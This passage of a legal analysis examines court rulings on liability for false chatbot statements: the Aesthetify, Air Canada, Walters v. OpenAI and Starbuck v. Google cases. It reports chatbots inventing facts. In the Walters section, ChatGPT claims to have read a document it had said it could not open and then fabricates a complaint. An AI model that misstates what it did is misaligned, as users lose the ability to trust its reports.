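Commentators disagree about which ruling is the better guide. The law firm Grünecker, in *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), sees "markedly different views" of the search operator's role and leans towards Berlin. It argues that attributing every generated answer to the provider would greatly expand liability and encourage providers to suppress too much. It also cites the EU's Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content, which does not assume that providers author everything their models generate. The code is weak support, because it is not binding and a transparency code is unlikely to settle who is responsible for a false statement. Grünecker also argues that overviews are a further step in the automatic processing search engines have always done, which is more convincing for a list of perfume sellers than for an invented accusation.

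Haigh sees a split between courts that treat AI as infrastructure and those that treat it as a speaker. She expects the Berlin approach to be challenged where an answer reads like a recommendation. The answers in the perfume case were already close to recommendations, since users had asked for alternatives and received a list of places to buy them.

*Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) quotes a Google spokesperson who said that the case the company lost in Munich concerned "specific and narrow errors" and not the basic way AI Overviews display web content. On that account, the Munich ruling would cover invented claims, and the Berlin reasoning would still apply to accurate summaries. The Munich court's passage on reworded reviews fits this reading less well.

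The perfume company could take its case to the Kammergericht, Berlin's higher regional court, but none of the commentators, writing in June and early July 2026, reports that it did. Even a win would have covered only Germany, because the court had no jurisdiction to issue an EU-wide ban against a company based in Ireland. As with the Munich dispute, the Federal Court of Justice could take up the question only in main proceedings. Even there, different panels handle personality rights and trademarks, and the EU court makes the final decision on what counts as using a trademark.

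## Chatbots on a company's own website: Aesthetify and Air Canada

The AI answers in the Munich and Berlin cases described other businesses. A chatbot on a company's own website mostly describes the company itself, which has often bought the software from somebody else, as in the dental practice example. In May 2026 a German court ruled against Aesthetify in a case with facts very similar to that example, two years after a Canadian tribunal had ruled against Air Canada. Neither the court nor the tribunal considered whether the company had adopted the chatbot's words.

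### Three answers about two doctors

Aesthetify GmbH in Recklinghausen offers Botox, laser and similar beauty treatments. Its managing directors, known publicly as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick, treat patients there and star in their own reality show, according to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026). Both are doctors, but neither is a *Facharzt*, a doctor who has completed officially recognized specialty training and passed the examination.

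The company's website had a chatbot that answered questions and offered to book appointments. On April 3, 2025, somebody asked it whether Rick and Nick were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, and it said yes. When asked which specialist title they held, it called them specialists in aesthetic medicine, and when asked whether they were specialists at all, it called them specialists in aesthetic treatments. The last two titles do not exist in Germany. Each answer ended by asking whether the visitor would like an appointment.

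A week later the consumer association of North Rhine-Westphalia sent Aesthetify a warning letter. The association asked for €260 to cover its costs and a signed promise, backed by a penalty, that the claims would not reappear. Aesthetify immediately switched the chatbot off and had it altered. It admitted that the answers were wrong and called them a regrettable technical oversight. But it did not sign the promise or pay, so the association sued.

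Under German law, such suits by consumer associations go directly to a higher regional court. The court in Hamm ruled on May 12, 2026 (4 UKl 3/25) and granted everything the association had asked for. The order forbids Aesthetify to describe its managing directors to consumers in any of the three ways. A culpable violation can bring a fine of up to €250,000 or detention for the managing directors. The company must also pay the €260 with interest and the costs of the case. Both the suit and the order were against the company, although DLA Piper writes that the court held the two doctors responsible.

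### Software as the company's conduct

Germany's Unfair Competition Act forbids misleading commercial acts, including false information about a business's qualifications. A commercial act is any conduct that promotes a business and is directly connected with selling its goods or services. Aesthetify argued that the answers were not its conduct because the chatbot calculated them autonomously from probabilities, with no human decision involved. An outside firm had developed, configured and trained the chatbot using only Aesthetify's own web pages and FAQs, none of which gave the two men a specialist title.

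If that account is correct, the mistake resembles the one about the aerospace professor, whom Bing confused with a convicted man. Aesthetify's website advertised some current or former employees as specialists, one of them in plastic surgery, and the chatbot may have transferred their titles to the managing directors. The court did not look for the cause because it made no difference under the court's reasoning.

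The court in Hamm relied on a 2021 ruling of the Federal Court of Justice (I ZR 113/20) about a program that assembled contracts from customers' answers to questions. That ruling attributed the contracts to the company behind the program, although no employee dealt with the individual customer. The judges in Hamm reasoned that a chatbot's statements must be attributed to the company in the same way. Although nobody at Aesthetify chose the sentence about plastic surgery, the company and its contractor chose to put the chatbot on the website in that form. For the same reason, the court rejected the "black box" defense, the argument that nobody can trace how the system arrived at an answer.

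The judges acknowledged that the chatbot, unlike the contract program, perhaps did not combine passages that people had written in advance. They replied that both programs handled each request without human involvement, and that the chatbot also drew on material supplied to it. This reply is only partly convincing. A person wrote any bad clause the contract program produces, but according to Aesthetify, no one ever wrote that Rick and Nick were specialists. The 2021 ruling shows that an automated act can still be the company's. It gives less support for holding a company responsible for a claim that nobody put into the system, so the court needed a second argument, about control.

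Aesthetify was liable even though it had bought the chatbot from an outside firm. Under the Unfair Competition Act, a court can also issue an injunction against a business for violations by its employees and contractors. The Hamm judgment therefore applies to companies that merely buy a chatbot, while the Munich court's reasoning about Google's algorithms may not.

### What the repair proved

To fix the chatbot, Aesthetify added an instruction to its prompt, the standing text that a model receives along with each question, to answer neutrally when a question contained the word "Facharzt". It also added a filter that suppressed the word in finished answers. The false claims then stopped, which the court took as proof that Aesthetify had decisive influence over how the chatbot communicated. According to *A chatbot gone astray*, a commentary by the law firm Härting, the decisive test is whether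 the company is responsible for the tool and can exert sufficient influence over it.

The repair is good evidence that Aesthetify could limit what its chatbot told visitors, even if it did not supervise individual answers. It is much weaker evidence that the company was careless, because a company can often block an error once somebody has reported it. If a successful repair proved that the company should have prevented the error, companies would be at fault for most false outputs that anyone complained about.

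In American law, Federal Rule of Evidence 407 bars a plaintiff from using later repairs to prove negligence, partly so that fear of a lawsuit does not discourage repairs. But it allows them as proof of control if the defendant denies having had it. The rule would allow the Hamm court's main argument, since the association wanted an injunction and did not have to prove fault. But the court went further in a second argument, saying that because the change had been easy, Aesthetify could reasonably have been expected to make it before launch.

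A company that buys a chatbot whose settings it cannot change could argue that it lacked the influence the court described. The argument would probably fail in Germany, because the court also relied on the operator setting the system in motion, and because an operator can nearly always turn the chatbot off, as Aesthetify did when it received the letter.

### Foreseeable questions and trusting customers

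Aesthetify cited the 2013 autocomplete ruling, under which Google had to act only after learning of an unlawful suggestion. The company argued that it also had no reason to take precautions before anyone complained. The court answered that the 2013 ruling concerned liability as an "interferer", a category that German courts no longer use for this kind of unfair competition. It added that duties to check and monitor apply to businesses that give other people an opportunity to break the law, such as online marketplaces. Because the chatbot was not another person, the court treated the violation as Aesthetify's own.

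The judges then explained why Aesthetify would have lost even under the rules it cited. People considering cosmetic treatment want to know whether the doctor is a specialist, partly because the media have reported on botched procedures for years. Aesthetify evidently knew this, since it advertised its other doctors' titles. The law also sets strict standards for health care businesses. The company or its contractor should therefore have expected the question and realized that the chatbot might invent an answer.

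This reasoning is persuasive for questions central to a company's business. It would be harder to apply to an unusual question that no careful operator would have thought to test. The outcome would then depend on the court's main argument, that the chatbot's conduct is the company's own. The judges found the three questions put to Aesthetify's chatbot neutral and left open what happens when a user provokes a false answer with a slanted question.

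Aesthetify finally argued that the false titles could not have influenced anyone's decision, because consumers know that AI makes mistakes and would also look at the doctors' profiles on the website, which were correct. The court replied that no such general knowledge existed. It thought that many consumers particularly trust a computer's answer because they regard machines as less fallible than people, but it cited no research for this. The court also replied that Aesthetify would hardly have chosen a chatbot to communicate with potential customers if they generally distrusted chatbots. This reply is stronger because it does not depend on psychology.

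The judgment was not final when it was issued. The court gave permission to appeal to the Federal Court of Justice because the attribution of a chatbot's false statements raised new legal questions. *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), a case summary by the law firm CMS, mentions only that permission as of June 2026. DLA Piper wrote in the same month that the case "remains on appeal", but permission to appeal does not show that Aesthetify appealed. If it did, the Federal Court of Justice can decide the question directly, because these were main proceedings.

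### A refund for a funeral flight

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced prices for people traveling because of a death in the immediate family. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already traveled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. But the words "bereavement fares" in that answer linked to a page stating that the policy did not cover requests made after the trip.

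An Air Canada employee told Moffatt by phone that the reduced fare would be about C$380 each way. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets at the full price and applied for the reduction on November 17. After months of emails, an Air Canada representative admitted in February 2023 that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed out that it had also linked to the correct page. The airline offered a C$200 coupon, which Moffatt did not accept. The dispute went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims and decided this one without an oral hearing.

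In the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called this "a remarkable submission". The "separate legal entity" wording is Rivers's paraphrase, but many accounts attribute it to Air Canada, including a press report quoted in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of a California bill.

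Rivers held that the chatbot was simply part of the website, and that Air Canada was responsible for all the information there, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. He treated the claim as one for negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that:

- Air Canada owed a duty of care;
- its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading;
- it made the statement negligently;
- Moffatt reasonably relied on it;
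- the reliance caused a loss.

A business owes its customers a duty of care, and Rivers found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, though he did not say what reasonable care would have involved. Air Canada had not explained why customers should trust the bereavement page more than the chatbot, or why they should have to check one part of its website against another. Aesthetify's argument about the correct profile pages failed for much the same reason.

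The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages, the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the two flights would have cost at the reduced fare. With interest and tribunal fees, the total came to C$812.02. Under Rivers's method, the damages should have been C$10 higher, because he added up the two full fares incorrectly.

The decision is famous but carries little legal weight, because the tribunal's rulings do not bind other courts. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message sent to a mailing list of legal scholars soon after the decision, Hedley (2024) called the ruling a "low-level decision" that analyzed the problem rather superficially. Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how its chatbot worked. The conversation took place before the release of ChatGPT, and the chatbot may have been returning prepared text. If so, the false sentence was the airline's own in the ordinary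 sense, because an employee or contractor had written it.

Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes the ruling as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed automated tools. That is a fair description, so the ruling is useful authority on a company's responsibility for its website but offers little guidance on claims that a model invents. The Hamm judgment is more informative about invented claims because Aesthetify said that none of its texts contained the false titles.

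Many such disputes involve too little money to reach a court. Bilanz's *Hilfe, falsche Info vom Chatbot! Wer jetzt haftet* (2026) describes a Swiss father who asked the chatbot of the mobile phone company GoMo about roaming charges before his daughter's language course in France. It told him that her plan included up to three gigabytes of data. She used much less but still got a bill for 44 francs. GoMo offered to cancel the charge only if she moved to a plan costing five francs more. Its parent company, Salt, refunded the money after a Swiss radio consumer program took up the case. In a suit like the one against Aesthetify, an association can obtain an order without finding a customer who lost money, so such suits may do more than customers' own claims to change what companies let their chatbots say.

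### Why nobody had to prove adoption

Adoption matters when a statement originates with someone else, like the newspaper articles that Protective Apparel gave its distributor. The Aesthetify and Air Canada chatbots answered in their company's name, on its website, about its own doctors or fares. No outside source had made the false claims, and the visitor had only asked a question. Anyone who reads on a clinic's website that its director is a specialist will assume the clinic is saying so.

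The companies were also in the best position to know whether the statements were true. Aesthetify knew which titles its managing directors held, and Air Canada had set the refund rules. A company whose search engine summarizes complaints about an unfamiliar publisher does not have that knowledge. This is a good practical reason to hold a company responsible for its chatbot's statements about its own business, even if nobody there has read them.

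The two decisions fall slightly short of making companies strictly liable for what chatbots say on their websites, although DLA Piper suggests they may show courts doing so in effect. Moffatt's claim required negligence, although Rivers inferred it from rather little, and a German competitor claiming damages for the same false titles would have to prove fault. Rivers's sentence about "all the information on its website" is also broader than his case required. Taken literally, it would cover customer reviews, for which a company may have intermediary protection.

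### The chatbot as an agent

Agency law is another way to test these results. Under the American doctrine of *apparent authority*, a company is responsible for what somebody does on its behalf if an outsider reasonably believes that the person has authority to act for it, and that belief comes from something the company did. A customer may assume that a clerk at an airline's ticket counter can explain its refund rules, because the airline put her there. If she gets the rules wrong, the airline may be liable even if it had told her not to discuss refunds.

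A chatbot does not fit the doctrine exactly, because an agent has to be a person. The Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006) treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, even when it malfunctions in a way nobody anticipated. Air Canada's argument therefore fails, because the chatbot's statements are the airline's own. The argument would fail even if the law treated the chatbot like an employee, because the airline would have given it apparent authority by inviting passengers to ask it about fares.

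The doctrine helps define the limits of the chatbot rulings because it requires the outsider's belief to be reasonable. Somebody who asks an airline about its refund policy easily meets that requirement, but somebody who coaxes a car dealer's chatbot into agreeing to sell a new car for one dollar does not, since no sensible buyer would think the dealer had authorized that price. A court that treats the chatbot purely as a tool would need another basis for rejecting the buyer's claim, such as the reasonable reliance requirement in *Moffatt*. The Hamm court's reservation about slanted questions leaves room for a similar limit in Germany.

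Suppose a visitor asks Aesthetify's chatbot about a rival clinic, and it replies falsely that the rival's surgeon has lost his license. Much of the Hamm reasoning would still apply. Disparaging a competitor promotes Aesthetify's own business, and the company could block questions about other clinics as easily as it blocked the word "Facharzt". A patient who heard the same thing from the receptionist would probably believe that the clinic knew something. But Aesthetify has no special knowledge of the surgeon's license, so the surgeon would find it harder to prove carelessness if he sought damages. His complaint would also be about harm to his reputation, rather than about relying on the answer as a customer.

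If the visitor asks about a local schoolteacher and the chatbot invents a criminal record, the reasoning is weaker still. The answer has no connection with selling beauty treatments, so unfair competition law no longer fits, and the teacher would have to rely on personality rights. The control argument remains, since Aesthetify could have confined its chatbot to questions about the clinic. But few visitors would believe that a beauty clinic vouches for facts about a schoolteacher, so apparent authority would help the teacher little. A court would have to ask whether the clinic produced or adopted the statement, as the Munich and Berlin courts did with Google. The same question arises for almost every answer from a search engine or general-purpose assistant, because people mainly ask them about things other than the company that runs them.

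### California's ban on blaming the machine

In the United States, DLA Piper found no decided case like *Moffatt* or Aesthetify's as of June 2026. The closest disputes it identified concern chatbots that allegedly practiced medicine or law without a license. California's Assembly Bill No. 316 (2025), which the governor approved on October 13, 2025, addressed one possible defense by adding section 1714.46 to the California Civil Code. It took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the *California Tech Legislation Roundup* by EPIC, a privacy advocacy group.

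The section applies when a plaintiff sues a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. This wording covers both the provider that built a chatbot and the company that put it on its website. The defendant may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had won with this argument and described the bill as a precaution. It cited *Moffatt* as its example of a defendant who had tried the argument.

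Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, objected that courts might read the bill to exclude any evidence about an AI system, including evidence that the harm was unforeseeable or partly someone else's fault. The version that became law expressly allows defendants to present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. This keeps the law fair to defendants but makes it narrower than it sounds. A company can no longer argue that its chatbot acted on its own, but it can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the chatbot would do.

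The two arguments often rest on the same facts. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) noted that courts may struggle to apply ordinary liability rules because autonomous systems can behave in ways their developers and deployers cannot foresee. The section does not remove that difficulty. In a case like Aesthetify's, the company could not claim that the chatbot's autonomy relieved it of responsibility, but it could still deny that it should have expected the false answer. The Hamm court rejected that second argument because patients so obviously want to know whether a doctor is a specialist. The argument would have a better chance of succeeding for a Californian company whose chatbot invented something about a stranger.

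The law does not create liability either. A passenger in Moffatt's position would still have to prove every element of misrepresentation, and the airline could argue that the firm that supplied the chatbot was partly at fault. The section might not apply to a suit like the German association's, because it refers to harm "to the plaintiff" and the chatbot misled potential patients, not the association.

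## Walters v. OpenAI: a warned user and a false answer

On May 3, 2023, the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT, OpenAI's general-purpose chatbot, about a lawsuit, and ChatGPT falsely said that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia a month later. On May 19, 2025, Judge Tracie Cason of the Superior Court of Gwinnett County ruled for OpenAI without a trial, partly because Riehl had been warned repeatedly that ChatGPT makes mistakes.

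### Ninety minutes with ChatGPT

Riehl edited AmmoLand.com, a news site about gun rights. He was also on the board of the Second Amendment Foundation (SAF), a gun-rights group, and had been friends with Walters for more than ten years. On the day of the conversation, SAF sued Bob Ferguson, then the attorney general of Washington State, over his office's investigation of the group. Riehl had SAF's press release and the complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit.

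OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) reconstructs the conversation from the chat logs. Riehl first pasted sections of the complaint into ChatGPT and got an accurate summary. He then started a new chat and pasted in only a link to the complaint. ChatGPT replied that it could not access the internet or read documents. When he pasted the link again, it apologized, claimed to have reviewed the document, and summarized a suit against an unnamed SAF treasurer for embezzlement. When Riehl asked whether it could read the link, it answered yes and named the defendant as Mark Walters, who had never been SAF's treasurer. It eventually supplied the full text of a complaint in a nonexistent case, *Gottlieb v. Walters*.

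Riehl found nothing about the accusation online, and the case number belonged to an unrelated case. When he asked for news reports, ChatGPT replied that its knowledge ended in September 2021. He then called Alan Gottlieb, the head of SAF, who told him the story was made up. This took about ninety minutes. Riehl never printed the accusation. It did not reappear when he and Walters entered the same prompts the next day.

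### Why Walters lost

Cason gave three independent grounds: the answer did not state facts, OpenAI was not at fault, and Walters had no damages to recover.

In Georgia, a statement is defamatory only if a reader could reasonably understand it as describing actual facts about the plaintiff. Cason held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have understood the answer that way. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), she pointed to ChatGPT's messages about its cutoff date and lack of internet access, OpenAI's disclaimers, and Riehl's admission that he knew from his own knowledge and research that the answer was false. Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* quotes her as adding that Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT could give "flat-out fictional responses".

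Walters had to show at least negligence, meaning that OpenAI took less care than a reasonable publisher in its position would have. He offered no evidence of what such a publisher would have done. He wrote in his brief that OpenAI had not disputed negligence, although OpenAI's brief had a section doing so. OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in reducing false output, and Walters did not try to rebut this. He argued instead that releasing a chatbot known to invent facts was negligent. Cason answered that this theory would amount to strict liability, because a developer would be liable for every error however careful it had been.

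That answer is sound, but Walters could have argued more narrowly that a careful developer would have prevented ChatGPT from claiming to have read a document it could not open. To succeed, he would have needed an expert to testify that this was feasible in 2023. Goldman also points out that OpenAI is so large that it more or less sets the industry standard by which the court judged it.

Cason then held that Walters was a public figure on gun rights and had to prove actual malice. Walters (2025), in *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment*, had objected that nobody was debating embezzlement at SAF until ChatGPT made up the allegation, and that a defendant cannot create the controversy that makes someone a public figure. The objection has some merit, but Walters would still have lost because he had not proved negligence either.

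Walters also used the warnings against OpenAI. His brief compared the company to a neighborhood gossip who begins, "I don't know if this is true or not, but". It also quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that he probably trusted ChatGPT's answers less than anybody on Earth. Cason required more than a general awareness of errors. AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025) explains that Walters needed evidence that someone at OpenAI could have known this particular answer would probably be false. No employee saw the answer before Riehl did. In such cases, a plaintiff can hardly meet that requirement unless someone has already complained about the same falsehood.

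Walters testified that he had not been harmed. Georgia presumes harm from a false accusation of crime, but Cason held that his admission rebutted the presumption. He could not get punitive damages because he had neither proved actual malice nor asked OpenAI for a correction. Walters replied that a correction would have been pointless because Riehl already knew the truth. Riehl didn't need a correction, but a request would also have put OpenAI on notice in case ChatGPT repeated the accusation to someone else.

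Fault and damages would have mattered less in Munich, where the publishers wanted only an order to stop. Even there, Walters would have had a weaker case than the publishers, because the claims about Verlagshaus24 reappeared after a complaint and the accusation against Walters apparently did not.

### The warnings Riehl had seen

Several of OpenAI's warnings were general. The sign-up screen and the terms of use said that ChatGPT could produce incorrect information, and the terms told users to check it. A line below the text box warned that ChatGPT "may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". These notices applied equally to the accurate summary and the invented one, so they did not help Riehl tell the two apart.

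The message that ChatGPT could not read documents was much more useful. It concerned the task Riehl had set, and anyone who took it seriously would have known that the summary had no basis. Riehl could also compare the answer with the real complaint, and as an SAF board member he knew that Walters had never handled its money. The ruling is therefore strongest as a decision about a specific warning, given in the conversation to a reader unusually well placed to understand it.

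Even on those facts, the case was less clear than the ruling suggests. ChatGPT contradicted its warning when it claimed to have read the document. The message about its cutoff date came after it had named Walters, too late to affect how Riehl first understood the accusation. Walters's brief quotes Riehl's testimony that the text was "very convincing" and that he was "clearly suspecting Mark Walters". Riehl also testified that he had stopped believing the message about internet access, and that he learned only from Gottlieb that the accusation was false. OpenAI replied in its brief that he had known at once that the summary did not match SAF's complaint, but conceded in a footnote that at one point he suspected ChatGPT had found some other lawsuit against Walters.

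A judge deciding a case without a trial must view the evidence in the light most favorable to the party opposing the motion, so Riehl's suspicion arguably deserved more weight. Cason also wrote that a reasonable user like Riehl would not have believed the answer stated facts "without attempting to verify it", but a user can doubt a factual claim and still recognize it as one. Somebody who checks whether a friend has embezzled money has understood the answer as a claim that he did. The stronger reason for OpenAI to win was that the only reader had found out the truth and Walters had suffered no harm.

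Most readers know less than Riehl did. An employer who asks a chatbot about a job applicant usually has no court file to check the answer against and no mutual friend to call. If the answer mentions embezzlement, the employer may hire someone else even without fully believing it, because that is easier than checking.

Lawyers who have written about the case mostly warn against reading too much into it. Goldman thinks it offers only limited insights because Walters's claim was so weak. Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* calls the grounds narrow and predicts harder cases involving users who do not know that chatbots invent facts, falsehoods that reach millions, and companies that ignore repeated complaints. The Georgia trial court's decision does not bind other courts, though a Delaware court has since considered it in a suit against Google.

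### Hedging a claim and disowning it

A notice can tell readers that a statement may be false or that it is not the company's own. The notice under Bard, Google's earlier chatbot, did both, saying that Bard might display inaccurate information that did not represent Google's views.

The difference matters because a company can succeed on one point and fail on the other. A novel is entirely its publisher's responsibility, but readers do not take its plot as fact. A bookseller may stock a biography full of factual claims without being responsible for them as author or publisher. Hedging makes readers less likely to take an output as fact, while disowning the output weakens the case that the company is responsible for it as author or publisher.

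Cason's ruling concerns hedging, but earlier in the case OpenAI had tried to disown the answer. Its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Amended Complaint* argued that the company had not published it, and Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI* explains that OpenAI relied on its terms of use, which assign outputs to users and make users responsible for them. The court denied that motion in January 2024 without giving reasons. OpenAI's later, successful brief did not list publication among its arguments. Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response* reports that the claim failed for lack of publication, but this was not one of Cason's three grounds.

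If anything, the judge's reasoning on negligence points the other way, because she asked what a reasonable publisher "in OpenAI's position" would have done. She did not have to decide whether OpenAI was a publisher, so a company that cites *Walters* to show that an output is not its own statement is citing it for something the court did not decide.

The argument from the terms of use is also weak on its merits. Riehl agreed to the terms but Walters did not, so they could not take away Walters's rights. Assigning an output to the user gives the user the right to use the text but does not mean the user wrote it, just as the recipient of a letter owns the paper without having written the letter.

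The answer said that Gottlieb had alleged the embezzlement in court. American law protects fair reports of court proceedings, but Gottlieb had made no such allegation. If an invented attribution were enough to disown a statement, a model's false citations would help the company avoid responsibility.

### Volokh's argument against disclaimers

Two years before the ruling, Volokh had argued in "Large Libel Models?" (2023) that a general warning does not excuse a specific false claim. An excerpt on The Volokh Conspiracy gives the example of a newspaper that reports its research shows John Smith is a child molester, but adds that this might be inaccurate. Smith could still sue, and a front-page warning that the paper sometimes makes mistakes would protect it even less. If someone who repeats an accusation can be liable even after saying they don't believe it, a notice that only admits the possibility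 of error should not be enough.

Volokh accepts that labels such as "fiction" or "parody" can prevent liability, because a reader who understands them does not take the text as a claim about the world. AI companies instead warn that their output may contain errors, and in Volokh's view output with such a warning still makes factual claims.

The best reply is that a statement's meaning depends on the whole conversation, so a chatbot's answer can differ from a rumor. Someone who repeats a rumor implies that another person has made the accusation, perhaps with some reason. A user who has just learned that ChatGPT cannot open a document, and then receives a summary of it, has reason to think that nobody made the accusation. On this view, the summary is closer to a guess than to a report.

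The reply works well for the message about the link, at least until ChatGPT contradicted that message, but poorly for the line under the text box. OpenAI cited several cases in which cautious language prevented liability, including one in which the statements themselves were full of phrases such as "we believe" and "we do not know". ChatGPT used no such words when it named Walters as the defendant. Walters similarly objected in his brief that OpenAI had offered only "generic disclaimers" and had presented the accusation as fact.

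In *The First Stab Theory*, Volokh discusses another argument for the companies, which he considers perhaps the strongest for immunity. It holds that an AI answer can be a valuable first attempt at research, which the user then checks. Riehl used ChatGPT in roughly this way. But a rumor can also be a useful lead for a reporter, and the law protects people who pass on rumors only in narrow circumstances. In a review for JOTWELL, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, the tort scholar John Goldberg finds Volokh's analysis largely persuasive but considers the prospects for liability "less grim" than Volokh does.

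AEI praises Cason's ruling for encouraging developers both to warn users and to reduce errors. The ruling certainly encourages warnings, but it gives a weaker incentive to reduce errors. Cason considered the lack of defamatory meaning enough by itself to rule for OpenAI, so a developer whose warnings succeed on that ground never has to show that it was careful, and adding a notice costs much less than making a model more accurate.

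Warnings may also lose their effect as the technology improves. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, expects users who trust AI more to treat its answers as fact whatever the disclaimers say. A warning that persuaded a judge in 2025 might then not stop the typical user from believing a false answer, and experiments on how people read warnings could test whether this is already the case. Tedone also thinks that a claimant like Walters would struggle in England because English law requires serious harm to reputation, which is hard to show when the only reader did not believe the statement.

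### If Riehl had printed the accusation

If Riehl had published the accusation on AmmoLand.com, the republication rule would have applied to him, and OpenAI's warnings would not have protected him. His readers would not have seen them, and printing an unchecked accusation from a tool that warns about invented facts looks careless. AEI would call such a journalist both negligent and reckless, though recklessness is less certain because it depends on what the particular journalist thought. Riehl's testimony that he "knew something was off" helped OpenAI, but it would have been strong evidence for Walters against him.

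Fuller (2026), in *Defamation by AI*, suggests that even if AI companies keep winning defamation cases, claims against people who repeat false outputs could rise sharply. The wire-service defense would rarely help those people because it assumes a reliable source.

Publication would also have weakened two of OpenAI's three grounds. OpenAI could no longer have relied on Riehl's disbelief, and Walters could have pointed to an audience that took the accusation seriously. OpenAI would then have argued that this harm came from Riehl's decision to publish. Section 576 of the Restatement makes the original publisher responsible for harm caused by someone else's repetition if, among other things, the repetition was reasonably to be expected. Not every state follows that rule, but where it applies, OpenAI could cite its warnings to argue that it expected users to check before publishing. But Riehl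 had used ChatGPT to write first drafts of articles for his website, and a company that knows people write with its product can expect some of them to publish its mistakes.

Walters would still have lost on fault with the evidence he presented. A private person with expert evidence of a preventable error would have a better chance, and could also sue the journalist. If an employer reads a false answer and quietly rejects an applicant, the applicant has no journalist to sue. A rule that protects the AI company because it warned the employer may therefore leave the applicant without a remedy.

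## Two American suits against Google: Starbuck and Wolf River

Nobody had complained to OpenAI about the embezzlement story before ChatGPT produced it, and Walters testified that it had not harmed him. Two later suits against Google differ on these points, though both plaintiffs' accounts are still allegations. Robby Starbuck, a filmmaker, journalist and activist, says he repeatedly told Google that its AI was making up accusations against him. Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, says customers canceled contracts because AI Overviews reported a government lawsuit that did not exist.

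### Starbuck's complaints

In December 2023 Starbuck learned that Bard, then Google's chatbot, was falsely linking him to a white supremacist. He objected in a post on X that tagged Google and its chief executive, and a Google employee contacted him the same day. Google merged Bard with its newer AI, Gemini, in February 2024, and Starbuck complained on X again two weeks later. The employee then wrote that she had tried to help without success and had resigned the day before.

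Starbuck wrote to Google again on July 31 and August 12, 2025, and both letters reached its legal department. In October he sued over 22 outputs that came after the second letter, dated between August 14 and October 17. They included false claims that at least eight women had accused him of sexual misconduct, that he had taken part in the January 6, 2021 riot at the US Capitol, and that he had shot a man in the leg. Starbuck says that Google's AI invented these claims and sources for them. Google does not contend that any of the claims are true.

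These facts come from Starbuck's complaint. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Adams (2026) had to accept them as true when she ruled on Google's motion to dismiss, and she said she was not endorsing them. She denied the motion in full for the Delaware Superior Court on July 24, 2026. In Delaware, a complaint survives if success is "reasonably conceivable", which is closer to possibility than to the plausibility that federal courts require. Much of the opinion depends on this low standard.

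### Who received the outputs

Google argued that Starbuck had not identified anyone else who received any of the 22 outputs. If he was their only reader, there was no publication. His complaint named his children and colleagues as recipients. It also described two people who approached him in 2025, one to ask about assault allegations and the other apparently convinced that he had been at the Capitol riot. Finally, Google's AI had told Starbuck that 2,843,917 users had received false statements about him.

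Adams held that this was enough, because a plaintiff defamed before a mass audience does not have to list the readers. She cited a federal decision noting that courts presume publication when an article appears in a periodical. That comparison fits a chatbot poorly, because a model writes a new answer for each user, while everyone who buys a magazine gets the same article. Millions of people could have asked about Starbuck without any of them reading about the shooting.

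The judge filled this gap by inferring in Starbuck's favor that at least some of the 2.8 million users received the outputs he is suing over, but warned that Starbuck may find this hard to prove. Starbuck's lawyer also acknowledged at the hearing that the two unnamed people would eventually have to give their names and testify.

Google cited *Walters* to argue that the claim fails if no reader believed the output. Adams replied that Delaware law requires only that a third party would understand the statement's defamatory meaning, not that anyone believed it. Under that rule, a claim does not fail merely because a reader like Riehl checks the accusation and finds it false. The Georgia court in *Walters* also considered whether a reasonable reader could have taken the output as fact. Adams did not reject that question, but she thought it needed evidence about how each reader came to see the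 output, which the Georgia court had and she did not.

### Warnings without evidence

Google argued that its warnings prevented any reasonable person from relying on the outputs, and that they showed it had not acted with actual malice. But Starbuck's complaint did not mention the warnings, and Google had not attached them as an exhibit. Google asked the court to take judicial notice of them. A court takes judicial notice when it accepts a fact without proof because nobody can reasonably dispute it.

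Adams declined because nothing showed which notices had appeared to the people who read about Starbuck, how they were worded, or how prominent they were at the time. Under her ruling, a company cannot win at the outset merely by pointing out that it publishes warnings. Warnings may still be effective, and Google can raise them again with evidence.

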